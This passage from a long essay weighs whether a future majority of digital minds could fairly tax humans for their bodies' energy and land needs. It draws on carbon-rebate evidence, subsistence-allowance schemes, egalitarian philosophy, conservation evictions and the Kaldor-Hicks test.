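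When Douenne and Fabre told respondents whether a household like theirs would probably gain, only about one in eight of those who had wrongly expected to lose changed their minds. People who had expected to gain or break even were far more willing to believe bad news. Those who already opposed the tax were the most likely to dismiss good news about it, which suggests that some believed it would cost them money because they disliked it. Douenne and Fabre estimated that a majority would accept the tax if people believed that both they and the poor would gain and that it would help the climate, but they found no easy way to convince people of these things.

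Switzerland and Canada provide evidence of what people think of a carbon tax after years of receiving payments, which a survey about a hypothetical tax can't show. Switzerland has charged for the carbon in heating fuels since 2008, at 120 francs a tonne since 2022. It returns about two-thirds of the revenue to residents and businesses. Every resident, including children, gets the same amount, recently around 60 francs a year, deducted from their compulsory health insurance bill.

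Canada's federal government introduced a charge on consumer fuels in 2019, in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. The charge rose from C$20 a tonne to C$80 in 2024. About 90% of the money went back to households, and most got back more than they paid directly. In Ontario, the final full-year rebate was C$560 for the first adult, C$280 for a spouse and C$140 for each child, so a couple with two children received C$1,120.

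For *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times, before and after the carbon charge began, and a large sample of Swiss residents. In both countries, many people didn't know about the rebate, and people tended to underestimate how much they got. When the researchers told respondents the true amount, support rose only modestly in Switzerland and didn't rise in Canada. Canadians who learned the amount were somewhat more likely to think that they lost money overall.

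Later events fit these findings. In 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have allowed a much higher levy, but the existing levy and its rebate continued. In Canada, the Conservative opposition campaigned for years to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, whose own party had introduced the charge, became prime minister in March 2025 and ended it from 1 April, shortly before an election. The last rebate went out that month.

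These results show that a rebate doesn't reliably build a group of voters who will defend it, though they don't show that rebates are useless. This should worry humans who hope to live on a dividend under a digital majority. Canada ended the charge and the rebate together, but a legislature could end the rebate and keep the tax.

Humans in a society shared with digital minds would have better reasons for pessimism than the French had in 2019. Copying digital minds would shrink each equal share of the dividend until almost every human lost money, so humans would be right to disbelieve official assurances to the contrary.

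### Free water and cheap first units

Other governments have tried to protect basic needs by charging little or nothing for the first part of what people use. In 2001, South Africa adopted a policy of giving each household 6,000 litres of free water a month, which is 25 litres a day for each person in a household of eight. Beyond that amount, customers pay rates that rise as they use more.

In *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg*, residents of a poor part of Soweto argued that the city's free water allowance was too small. The city had installed prepaid meters that cut off the water when the free amount ran out, unless the household bought more. Several families often shared a plot and one connection, so their free water ran out early. The High Court ordered 50 litres per person per day, and the Supreme Court of Appeal reduced this to 42. In 2009 the Constitutional Court overturned both orders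 and ruled that the city's policy was reasonable, in part because judges were badly placed to decide how much water people needed. Many cities, including Johannesburg, have since limited free water to households that register as poor.

Increasing block tariffs, which charge less for the first units of water or electricity than for later ones, have a similar problem. The economist Dale Whittington pointed out in 1992 that poor families in developing countries often share a connection or buy water from a neighbour. Their combined use pushes the meter into the expensive blocks, so they can pay more per litre than a rich couple with their own tap. People with no connection at all don't benefit from the cheap block.

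### Protections when minds can be copied

An allowance given to each household or connection is hard to multiply by copying digital minds. A million of them in one data centre would share a single free allowance, as families on a crowded plot in Soweto did. Their owners would try to get a separate account for each mind, and if they succeeded, a cheap first block would become a permanent discount for digital minds. A ten-watt mind uses about seven kilowatt-hours a month, so it would never use up a first block of, say, 300 kilowatt-hours, which a human household in a cold country would use up in the first week or two of winter.

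An allowance for each person is much easier to abuse. Suppose the law lets every mind use 1,000 watts tax-free, and a company makes a thousand copies of a ten-watt mind. The company can claim a million watts, but the copies use only 10,000. If the law lets it pool the allowances, it can run a factory on the other 990,000 watts tax-free, or it can sell them if that is allowed. Smaller payments for additional family members, as in Canada, would slow the copying but not stop it, because every extra copy would still bring in money.

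A government could prevent this by forbidding transfers or by fixing the total amount of tax-free energy, but a fixed total creates a different danger. In the earlier illustration, ten billion humans each use 2,500 watts, a trillion digital minds each use ten, and the tax is five cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose that before digital minds existed, the government let each human use 1,000 watts tax-free, or ten trillion watts in total. The table compares the rules it could adopt afterwards, assuming that nobody changes their energy use and ignoring how the government uses the revenue.

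| Rule | Tax-free use per human | Tax-free use per digital mind | Yearly tax per human | Yearly tax per digital mind | Human share of all tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | None | None | $1,096 | $4.38 | 71% |
| Old total, divided equally among all minds | 9.9 W | 9.9 W | $1,091 | $0.04 | 99.6% |
| Allowance for human bodies only | 1,000 W | None | $657 | $4.38 | 60% |
| Each mind's own basic needs | 1,000 W | 10 W | $657 | $0 | 100% |

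Dividing the old total equally gives a human less than a tenth of the energy in their food and gives a digital mind nearly everything it needs. As with dividends, more copying would further weaken the protection.

An allowance tied to a human body's needs stays at 1,000 watts per person however many copies of digital minds there are. It also keeps those needs untaxed at any tax rate. At fifty cents per kilowatt-hour, a human using 1,000 watts would owe $4,383 a year without the allowance and nothing with it. The allowance doesn't protect wealth above subsistence, though. A human using 2,500 watts would still pay about $6,600 a year at that rate.

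The last row of the table seems the most even-handed, since it exempts what each kind of mind needs to keep existing. In this example, it also means humans pay all of the tax. Digital minds that used only what they needed would pay nothing however high the tax rate was, so they could vote to raise it without risk to themselves.

A discount on household energy bills couldn't deliver the full bodily allowance, because much of what a body needs comes as food, and the farm or fertiliser plant has already paid the tax. A cash credit would work better. The government would multiply the tax rate by the energy a body needs in a year and pay that sum to each human. For a continuous 1,000 watts, the credit would be $438 a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour and $4,383 at fifty cents. The credit should rise automatically with the tax, because otherwise a legislature could raise the tax without raising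 the credit.

Someone would have to decide who qualifies. A newborn baby has a human body, but a digital mind might rent one, or control several robots that need heated rooms. An emulation might argue that it recently gave up its body only because of the tax. Switzerland's method of payment offers a practical answer, because a register of people with compulsory health insurance is already close to a list of living human bodies. Copies would not appear on it unless the law required them to have health insurance too. Most humans are already on such a list, though the Irish dispute over personal numbers suggests that some would dislike it.

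Officials would also have to decide how much a body needs, and the South African courts couldn't agree on a figure even for water. A government could weaken a protection without changing the rule by lowering its estimate of human needs. People who live in cold places, or whose illnesses require extra heat or equipment, would suffer first.

### The power to stop a tax

The people who defeated these charges had votes, and many could also disrupt the economy. French protesters blocked roads and fuel depots, which cost shops and employers money every day the dispute lasted. Hundreds of thousands of Irish households refused to pay, too many for a water company to take to court. Danish farmers negotiated their tax before it became law. New Zealand's farmers produce much of what the country exports. In Canada, an approaching election alone gave opponents enough leverage.

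If digital minds were the majority, they would outvote humans, and a strike would achieve nothing if humans had stopped working. Blocking a roundabout would disrupt other humans' food deliveries more than it would disrupt a data centre. Refusing to pay a tax works poorly when the authorities can collect it directly from bank accounts or through food prices. Humans who still owned power stations, transmission lines or the land beneath them would have more leverage, but using it would risk a conflict with a government that controlled the courts and the police.

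## Is it fair to charge people for what their bodies need?

Humans who couldn't stop a footprint tax could still object that it was unfair, and digital minds with a sense of justice would have to consider whether the objection was right. Philosophers have long argued about a similar question among humans, that of who should pay when one person needs more than another to live equally well.

### The case for charging

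A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from growing wheat or from flying to a party. The philosopher Vance quotes John Broome's view that emissions are an injustice to the people they harm, and then raises a puzzle. If a joyride is wrong because it emits carbon dioxide, cooking dinner seems wrong for the same reason. Vance makes the same point about breathing, though breathing adds no net carbon dioxide to the air.

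One answer is to let people emit carbon for any purpose, from cooking to joyrides, as long as they pay for the harm. Someone whose house floods loses just as much whether the emissions came from cooking or from joyrides. If the law exempts cooking, the victims in effect subsidise the meal, and some of them may be digital minds much poorer than the cook.

Defenders of the tax could add that society doesn't usually owe anyone a subsidy for an expensive way of living. A man who chooses to heat a castle can't make his neighbours pay for it. To a digital mind, a human body might look like that castle, an inefficient home for a mind that could live on a server. Defenders could also point out that, at the invented city's ratio, the energy that keeps one human alive would support 120 digital minds.

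The argument from harm is sound, but it justifies only the corrective tax, which at $100 a tonne would be no more than $250 a year on a person's food emissions. It also doesn't settle who should get the revenue. To justify taking much more than this tax from humans, a digital majority would need another reason, such as that digital minds would benefit more from the resources or that having a body is a choice.

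### Minds that gain more from each kilowatt-hour

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They think a low cost of living is only one way a digital mind could become one. It could run fast enough to experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Engineers could remove the boredom that cuts human pleasures short, or design a mind whose desires are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also create pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. There was little evolutionary pressure for such pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Some of these routes matter only under particular theories of well-being, but Shulman and Bostrom think most popular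 theories allow at least one.

Such minds would resemble the "utility monster" that Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total welfare. The monster gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose, so the theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but there could be millions of good lives. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would have to give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They add that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Someone who thinks it wrong to seize property may still think that public money should go wherever it does the most good.

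Amartya Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) describes a similar case among humans, in which a disabled person gets half as much satisfaction from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Suppose they share $100,000 and satisfaction rises with the square root of income. Total satisfaction is greatest when the pleasure-wizard gets $80,000 and the disabled person gets $20,000. Equal satisfaction would require the reverse. Sen objects that utilitarianism makes the disabled person doubly worse off, since they get less satisfaction from the same income and are then given less income. He doesn't deny that the size of a benefit matters, but he thinks other things matter too.

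It also matters whether the digital minds that would benefit already exist. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the idea that one digital mind could outweigh one human with the idea that many digital minds could do so collectively. If 120 existing digital minds will die without the energy that one human uses, their claim to it is very strong. If a company would create them only after the human gave up the energy, no one is being deprived yet. Some philosophers hold that morality is about making people happy, not creating more happy people, so minds that nobody has created would have no claim. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

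They prefer a compromise to either side taking everything. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, a utilitarian would lose only about a ten-thousandth of the best possible outcome. Humans might find this at least 90% as good as owning everything, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold for that 0.01% to match today's entire economy, which would take about 13 years if output doubled every year, or about 310 years if it grew 3% a year.

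The compromise works much worse for land, because the amount of land doesn't grow. A 0.01% share of the Earth's habitable land is a million hectares, enough to feed fewer than two million people on today's diet. Humans would need a larger share of farmland, or food from factories or from beyond the Earth.

Digital minds might also abandon the arrangement once they were in control. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, though they acknowledge that engineering someone's consent may be objectionable. They compare protecting humans to the common practice of supporting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But they warn against defending human privilege in ways that resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Humans would therefore do better to appeal to needs that could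 entitle any mind to support.

### Needs and luxuries

Henry Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) distinguishes between the two kinds of emissions in its title. Shue objected to proposals to cut emissions wherever it cost least, because that might mean asking a poor family to give up its cooking fuel before a rich one gave up its second car. New Statesman (2008) illustrates the difference with an African farmer feeding his family and an American dermatologist flying to Las Vegas for the weekend. Even if both emit the same amount, the farmer has a much stronger claim to keep emitting it.

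Shue's later *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* explains that he wanted to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from being priced out of energy by schemes such as cap-and-trade. Humans in a digital economy could be priced out in the same way. The article also shifts its focus from subsistence emissions to subsistence energy, because clean power can now be as affordable as fossil fuel. This helps to answer critics who say that people have a right to the means of a decent life, but not a right to pollute. People who can heat their homes with solar power still need the heat, even though they don't need to burn coal for it.

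The distinction protects digital minds too, because a poor emulation needs electricity to continue existing. In the earlier illustration, each human used 2,500 watts. If a body needs 1,000 of those, the other 1,500 could run 150 ten-watt minds. On Shue's reasoning, the human should give up a second home if those minds would otherwise stop. Shue gives less guidance on what to do when no luxuries remain and one human's subsistence conflicts with that of a hundred digital minds.

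Shue's argument also does not protect most human wealth. A human with $500,000 who pays $438 a year in tax on 1,000 watts can still afford food. The tax threatens subsistence only if the rate is very high or the human is poor, and a payment to poor humans would meet Shue's concern without exempting rich ones.

### Is a body like a taste or a disability?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to separate the costs that people should bear themselves from those that others should share. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), he imagines a rich father dividing his estate among his children, one of whom is blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. Most people would give extra to the blind child but not to the playboy, even if the playboy would be miserable without champagne. Dworkin also describes Louis, who teaches himself to want plovers' eggs and old claret and then needs more money than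 other people to be equally satisfied.

Dworkin would give people equal resources and compensate them for handicaps, but not for their tastes and ambitions. G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argues that this draws the line in the wrong place. He thinks people should bear a cost if it reflects their own choice, and others should help if it is bad luck. He would refuse to compensate Louis because Louis cultivated his taste. But some people feel the cold badly and need thick sweaters and a lot of fuel to be comfortable. Cohen says Dworkin's theory treats this as an expensive taste for warmth. He thinks these people should get help with the bills because they didn't choose to feel the cold.

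A body's basic needs are clearly unlike Louis's taste, since nobody trains themselves to need food. Dworkin would probably agree, because he counts features of the body that help or hinder people among their circumstances. But needing food isn't a disability in the usual sense, because all humans need it, and nobody would have called it a disadvantage before there were minds that cost less to run. In a city where most minds ran on ten watts, needing food would become unusual and expensive, much as needing a wheelchair is expensive in a city built for people who can walk.

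Sen's approach avoids choosing between these labels. He observes that people's needs vary with their health, climate, work and body size, which affects how much food and clothing they require. Giving everyone the same goods ignores these differences, so Sen would instead look at "basic capabilities", meaning what people are able to do, such as feed themselves, find shelter, move about and take part in the life of their community. A disabled person has a claim to a wheelchair even if they are cheerful without one. By the same reasoning, a human has a claim to food even if they are content without it, and being blissful does not give a digital mind any extra claim.

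This is the best argument for giving humans more than an equal share, but humans might not like all its consequences. An emulation that needed 1.25 megawatts, like the exaflop mind described earlier, would use as much energy as 1,250 humans living on 1,000 watts each. If needing more always meant being owed more, humans would have to give it all that energy. They could reasonably refuse to keep creating such minds, but it would be harder to refuse energy to one that already existed. Sen doesn't say how to weigh one life that needs a lot of energy against many that need little. But he criticises theories that put the worst-off person first even against the interests of a billion others, so he can't ignore how many lives are affected.

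Dworkin offers a way to limit what others owe. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of lecture notes, explains that someone born blind can't buy insurance against blindness because the event has already happened. Dworkin therefore asks how much insurance people would have bought with equal wealth and an equal chance of becoming blind.

Suppose the minds in the earlier illustration had to choose how much insurance to buy against being human. One mind in 101 is human, so paying each human $10,000 a year would cost every mind $99 a year. Minds with an equal share of a rich economy would probably buy that much insurance. But $99 is more than five times the cost of running a ten-watt mind, so minds close to subsistence might buy only enough to cover the tax on 1,000 watts. With a tax of five cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost each of them $4.34 a year. How much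 a fair society owes humans for their bodies' needs would therefore depend partly on how rich it was.

### If a human could become an emulation

Nobody chooses to be born with a body, but a human who could safely become an emulation would be choosing to keep one. Cohen's 1989 argument gives the digital majority some support. He thinks people who can overcome a disadvantage can ask for help with the cost of overcoming it, but not for compensation if they keep it, unless compensation is cheaper.

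Suppose copying a person into software costs $50,000, and a person who isn't copied needs a yearly payment to cover the tax on 1,000 watts of continuous energy use. If the tax is five cents per kilowatt-hour and money earns 4%, fifty years of payments are worth about $9,400 today, so compensating the person is cheaper. At fifty cents, the payments are worth about $94,000, and copying looks cheaper. But a majority could produce this result just by raising the tax. A fair comparison would count the body's energy and environmental costs and leave out any part of the tax that exceeds the damage done.

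Cohen also assumes that the remedy is acceptable to the person. His example is a music lover who could lose a costly taste through an "inexpensive unrepugnant therapy". Becoming an emulation could be far worse than that. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If the scan leaves the body alive, the original human still needs food, and the copy is an additional mind. If the scan destroys the brain, the human may have died, and the emulation may be someone else with the same memories.

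The copy might not be conscious, either. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed computer could be, but not everyone agrees. Asking the copy wouldn't settle this, because a faithful emulation would say it felt just like the original whether or not it felt anything. Someone who thinks they have a one-in-five chance of not surviving the copying has as much reason to refuse as a patient facing an operation that kills one person in five. We don't usually treat that patient's wish to stay alive as an expensive taste. Humans with reasonable doubts could have the same excuse for refusing even if copying was in fact safe.

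A harder case is someone who is sure they would survive as a digital copy but wants to keep their body because they value it. Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, explains why Dworkin might refuse to compensate them. On Dworkin's view, people can claim compensation only for what they regard as a disadvantage. Louis, his example of someone with expensive tastes, can't call those tastes a handicap if he wouldn't give them up for cheaper ones. A human who would refuse to be copied even if it were free and safe seems to be in the same position.

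Cohen answers that someone can value a thing without valuing its price. Most people who love Alban Berg's music would be delighted if concerts were cheaper. Most people who love having a body would likewise be happy if it needed less fuel, so its expense isn't part of what they value. Cohen contrasts this with someone whose religion requires a monument because it is expensive. That person wouldn't want to be free of the cost, so others needn't pay it.

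Cohen went further in 2004, according to *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009). He came to think that society shouldn't expect people to give up chosen tastes that reflect their values, because this would ask them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them". Asking people to give up what their bodies need seems even more alienating than asking them to give up a taste in music. But Knight objects that almost any deliberately cultivated taste reflects some value judgment, so Cohen's view comes close to requiring compensation for everyone who is hard to satisfy, including Louis.

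A more limited principle in the same debate would compensate people for bad luck with prices. Knight imagines Steve, who learns to love steak when it costs £2, the same as a hamburger. The price of steak then rises to £10, which he couldn't have foreseen, and he can no longer change his taste. Cohen would compensate Steve because he isn't responsible for the expense. Humans would have a similar claim if they built their lives around having bodies before digital minds drove up the price of land. The claim would be weaker for an adult who became an emulation and then bought a new biological body at the higher price.

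Taxing people who stay biological would also affect how free that choice is. A high price doesn't by itself make a choice unfree, since people who prefer steak to beans pay more without being coerced. If the tax equals the harm that a body does to others, a human who stays biological pays only for that harm. But if digital voters set a much higher rate and keep the revenue, they are penalising humans for refusing to become digital. At fifty cents per kilowatt-hour, the human with $500,000 ran out of money in 30 years. Someone who becomes an emulation to avoid this may still think copying is unsafe but fear poverty more.

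Cohen thinks that choices can be more or less genuine, and that people have less cause for complaint the more they knew when they chose. A human deciding whether to become an emulation would not know the most important thing, which is whether they would survive. It seems fair to ask a human who has no doubt that they would survive to pay for the harm their body does, but not to treat everyone else's refusal to become an emulation as a lifestyle choice.

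### Earlier occupants and new claimants

Humans would also have occupied the land first. John Locke argued in 1689 that people can come to own unclaimed land by working it, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others. Humans would already own nearly all land, leaving little for digital minds to claim. But a strict reading of Locke's condition would have invalidated most human claims to land long before digital minds arrived, since generations of humans have also been born with no land left to claim.

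Nozick proposed a weaker condition, that taking ownership mustn't make others worse off than if the land had stayed unowned. Humans could probably meet it, because most digital minds would owe their existence to an economy that depends on property. But Nozick thought that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever they like, even though the drought wasn't their fault. Similarly, humans who owned all the sites for solar panels couldn't fairly use them to keep digital minds on the edge of survival, nor could digital minds do that to humans by owning all the farmland. Locke also thought that someone in extreme need had a right to a share of other people's surplus. A destitute emulation might therefore have a claim on a rich human's second estate, but not on the field that keeps a human alive.

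First occupancy gives humans a weaker claim to the atmosphere than to land. A farmer can improve land by working it, but people who emit carbon dioxide use up room that others could have used. Humans have already emitted most of the carbon dioxide compatible with modest warming, so a rule that gave everyone, including digital minds, an equal share of past and future emissions might leave humans in debt.

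Another view is that everyone has an equal claim to the Earth because nobody made it. In Dworkin's version, shipwrecked people hold an auction in which they all have the same amount to spend. The division is equal if nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle of goods. As Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) explains, Dworkin doesn't rely on Locke's condition because he doesn't assume there will be enough for everyone.

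If every human and digital mind got an equal share of land, humans would soon have too little to feed themselves. The table shows the size of that share when ten billion hectares of habitable land are divided among eight billion humans and a growing number of digital minds.

| Digital minds per human | Land per mind | What a human could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,500 m² | Grow today's average diet twice over |
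| 1 | 6,250 m² | Just about grow today's average diet |
| 5 | 2,080 m² | Live on crops, with very little meat or milk |
| 100 | 124 m² | Grow about a fiftieth of today's average diet |

The 124 square metres in the last row is almost exactly the area of solar panels that a petaflop mind needs. That share would meet all of the mind's land needs but leave a human hungry, unless the human could afford to rent more. Dworkin's insurance is meant to correct for this kind of difference, so on his view an equal division of land wouldn't be fair without a further payment to humans.

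Equal shares also seem less fair when some claimants can get more by creating new claimants. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. The same rule could apply to land, so that each new mind's share came out of its creator's. This treats the creator rather like Louis, who may develop an expensive taste but can't make other people pay for it.

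Humans who wanted this rule would have to accept it for their own children. Shulman and Bostrom consider a principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But applying the rule to everyone would affect humans and digital minds differently. A couple with two children can eventually leave them two full shares, while a digital mind that makes a thousand copies and goes on living must divide one share among 1,001 minds.

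The copies might reasonably object that they never chose to be created. On Cohen's view, being born to a reckless creator is bad luck, and others should help. The creator should pay first, which is a good reason to require a bond before copying. If a bankrupt company leaves a million digital minds with no money for electricity, the government could pause them and store their memories until it found the money, but it would have to feed abandoned children straight away.

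## Could environmental reasons make the taking of human wealth legitimate?

The arguments from fairness support charging humans for the harm their bodies do. A digital majority that wanted more money could call the extra charge environmental too. People might accept a tax because it sounds green, even if the harm is far too small to justify it, or reject a well-justified one because they dislike the word "tax". So whether people would accept a taking doesn't show whether the environmental reason would justify it.

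### Calling a tax an offset

Researchers at Columbia University ran three online experiments with 898 Americans on what to call a carbon charge. In the first, 245 people chose between identical products at two prices. The higher price included a charge to pay for cutting carbon dioxide. For example, a return flight from New York to Los Angeles cost $352 instead of $345. Some participants read that the charge was a tax and others that it was an offset, but the two descriptions also gave slightly different reasons for the charge. In the second experiment, with 337 people and a single pair of flights, the descriptions differed only in the word "tax" or "offset".

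| Share choosing the more expensive product | First experiment, "offset" | First experiment, "tax" | Second experiment, "offset" | Second experiment, "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

Calling the charge a "tax" or an "offset" made little difference to Democrats, but Republicans were two to four times as likely to choose the more expensive product when it was called an "offset". In the second experiment, participants also wrote down their thoughts as they chose. Republicans who saw the word "tax" tended to think first of reasons to buy the cheaper ticket, and people whose first thoughts favoured one ticket usually listed more reasons for it overall.

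In the third experiment, the researchers told 316 people which reasons to list first. When people reversed their usual order, the gap between the parties disappeared. But fewer than half of the Republicans told to start with reasons for the taxed ticket did so, which makes this result less certain.

All these choices were hypothetical, and the charge on the flight was only $7. The label also had a smaller effect when the researchers asked whether the charge should be compulsory, as a footprint tax would be.

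Later tests have given mixed results. Hardisty, Beall and colleagues (2019), in *A carbon price by another name may seem sweeter*, found that airline customers preferred an offset, charged where fossil fuels are extracted or imported, over a tax on the flight itself. Funke, Konc and colleagues (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities from a Citizen’s Perspective*, asked 13,665 people in seven European countries about either a carbon tax or emissions trading, in which polluters buy and sell a limited number of permits. Opposition to emissions trading was 8 percentage points lower, mainly because more people were neutral about it. In Germany, opposition was no lower. The belief that trading costs less explained about 30% of the overall difference. Funke and colleagues also mention earlier work by Kotchen and others, in which people would pay as much for climate protection when it was called a "carbon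 tax" as when it was called "cap-and-trade".

Matching the message to people's politics can backfire. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Political framing for climate policy support*, introduced the same transport policies to 4,520 Swedes in three ways. The left-wing version referred to a fossil-free welfare state and a just transformation, the right-wing version referred to economic growth and value for money, and the third was neutral. Neither political version increased support among its intended audience, and left-leaning voters liked the policies less after reading the left-wing version than after the neutral one. Grist reports that supporters of a 2018 ballot measure in Washington State called their carbon price a fee on pollution, but the measure failed.

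A digital majority therefore could not count on a greener name to make humans accept losing $1,081 a year, as they would under the equal-dividend tax in the earlier illustration. Hiding the tax might work better, since people tend to prefer hidden taxes to visible ones and much of a footprint tax would reach humans through food prices. But a majority could pass the tax without human support, so the name might matter more to digital voters who would feel uneasy about simply taking the money. The experiments can't show how much it would matter to them, because the participants judged charges they would have to pay themselves.

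### Taking land for nature

Conservation offers better evidence of how people use environmental reasons to impose burdens on others. *Green Grabbing* (Fairhead, Leach and Scoones, 2012) takes its title from the journalist John Vidal's term for the appropriation of land and resources for environmental ends. In one of its examples, a company with British capital negotiated with Mozambique's government to lease 15 million hectares, 19% of the country, because trees grown there could earn money in carbon markets. The article opens a special issue of 17 cases from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

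Fairhead and colleagues concentrate on deals whose main purpose is environmental, rather than those in which investors mention the environment mainly to win approval for an ordinary plantation. If they are right that these deals can also be unjust, a taking can be wrongful even when the concern for nature is sincere. They also point out that people who stay on the land can still lose much of what it is worth to them, because of new rules about who may graze animals or collect wood. A footprint tax could do the same to humans who kept their farms.

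We can't infer from the 17 cases how often environmental projects are unjust, because "appropriation" implies injustice as Fairhead and colleagues use it. A fair purchase of land for a nature reserve would not count. The cases also involve transfers from the poor to the powerful. Humans who lived on their investments might be much richer than most digital minds, and would resemble Mozambican villagers only in having little say over the decision.

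Brockington and Igoe (2006), in *Eviction for Conservation*, collected every report they could find of evictions from national parks and other protected areas. The 246 reports covered 184 areas, out of more than 100,000 in the world. Only 55 of the reports examined in detail what happened to people's livelihoods, while 105 did little more than mention the removal. Few gave the number of people evicted, and those figures ranged from five families to tens of thousands of people. Another researcher's estimates for Africa ranged from 900,000 to 14.4 million, so the true number is very uncertain.

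The 184 areas are not an estimate of how many parks have evicted people. Brockington and Igoe read only English sources and knew southern and eastern Africa best. In their summary for the magazine Current Conservation, they say it is highly likely that many evictions went unreported, but they hesitate to use their review to describe the overall situation.

One of the best-documented cases is the removal of about 2,000 Tharu people from an enclave in Nepal's Royal Chitwan National Park between 1994 and 1999. Researchers worked with them before and after the move. The Tharu had expected their lives to improve, but they ended up on poor soil, three hours from water and without access to the forest. Elsewhere, conservation was only one of several motives. Tanzania's socialist government often used removals from protected areas to settle people in collective villages, and in South Africa and Namibia,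 clearing land for parks also served apartheid.

Brockington and Igoe suspect that losing access to land and forests has harmed more people than eviction has. Brockington later reviewed the evidence with David Wilkie, a conservationist who had disagreed with him about it. *Protected areas and poverty* (2015), their review, reports that people who lose a livelihood are also less likely to receive proper compensation than people who lose their homes.

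Conservationists have disputed some of the claims about evictions. Curran, Sunderland and colleagues (2009), in *Are Central Africa's Protected Areas Displacing Hundreds of Thousands of Rural Poor?*, say that nobody had been physically removed from the protected areas created in central Africa over the previous decade. Several of them worked for conservation organisations, so they knew the parks directly but also had an interest in the answer. They accept that the data were too poor to show how many people had lost income.

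Some people gain from living near a protected area. Naidoo, Gerkey and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the impacts of protected areas on human well-being*, studied more than 60,000 households in 34 developing countries, comparing those near protected areas with similar ones farther away. They found no evidence of harm, and households near protected areas with tourism were 17% wealthier and 16% less likely to be poor. In Costa Rica, tourism accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated fall in poverty due to protected areas, according to *Through what mechanisms do protected areas affect environmental and social outcomes?*. Humans who lost farmland to a footprint tax would get no such income unless someone paid to visit the land.

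A survey of people who live near a park today will also miss families who moved far away after losing their land, and an average over 34 countries can hide large local losses. Jago, Gizaw and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas*, found local losses when they compared 401 households near protected areas with 401 similar households elsewhere. Those near protected areas lost about a month of adequate food on average, while the others saw almost no change. The protected areas did help nature, reducing the expansion of farming by 44% where protection was strict and by 73% where it was less strict. Of the 25 areas that Jago and colleagues could assess in full, 20% benefited both nature and people, 12% benefited neither, and 68% benefited one at the other's expense.

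These studies show that an environmental benefit can be real even when the people who bear the losses are treated badly. They do not establish how large a benefit would justify those losses.

### When the winners could pay

Economists often answer that question with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off, even if they never pay that compensation. Governments reason in a similar way when they approve a road because its total benefits exceed its total costs.

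Suppose 100 villagers grow their food on 60 hectares. In the earlier example, a solar company could pay $30,000 a year for each hectare, or $1.8 million in total. Each villager would willingly leave for $12,000 a year, or $1.2 million in total. Moving them passes the test because the company could pay $600,000 a year more than the villagers would accept. If the company pays each villager $15,000 a year, everyone gains. If the police remove the villagers and the company pays nothing, the villagers lose $1.2 million a year, but the move still passes by the same $600,000.

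The result can also depend on who owns the land and how rich they are. The next table shows villagers who are more attached to their homes and who all need the same amount of food.

| Villagers | Question | Answer per villager | Total | Does removing them pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, own the land | What is the least you would accept to leave? | $20,000 | $2.0 million | No |
| Poor, don't own the land | What is the most you would pay to stay? | $3,000 | $0.3 million | Yes |
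| Rich, don't own the land | What is the most you would pay to stay? | $25,000 | $2.5 million | No |

Poor villagers might need the land as much as rich ones do, but they can't offer as much money for it. Willingness to pay therefore reflects wealth as well as need. This can hurt digital minds too. Suppose a town has 20,000 kilowatt-hours left to allocate. A rich human would pay $10,000 to heat a swimming pool with it, and 200 digital minds need it to go on existing. If each has $40, as in the invented city, they can offer only $8,000 in total, so giving the electricity to the pool passes the test.

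Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a pure transfer also doesn't count as a net loss. If a government took $1,000 from every human and gave it to digital minds at no administrative cost, total wealth would stay the same. The law would then pass the test if it also produced a climate benefit worth one cent.

The test would give humans some protection, because a tax well above the damage usually fails it. In the earlier voting example, the energy tax that digital voters preferred made them $10.7 trillion a year better off than the corrective tax would, but it cost humans $27 trillion, so the digital voters couldn't have compensated them for the loss.

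Defenders of the test can reply that arranging compensation for every decision is expensive, and that most people will win more than they lose over many decisions. The second claim is plausible when the winners and losers keep changing. But if a society repeatedly gave land and energy to whoever could support the most minds with them, humans would lose nearly every time.

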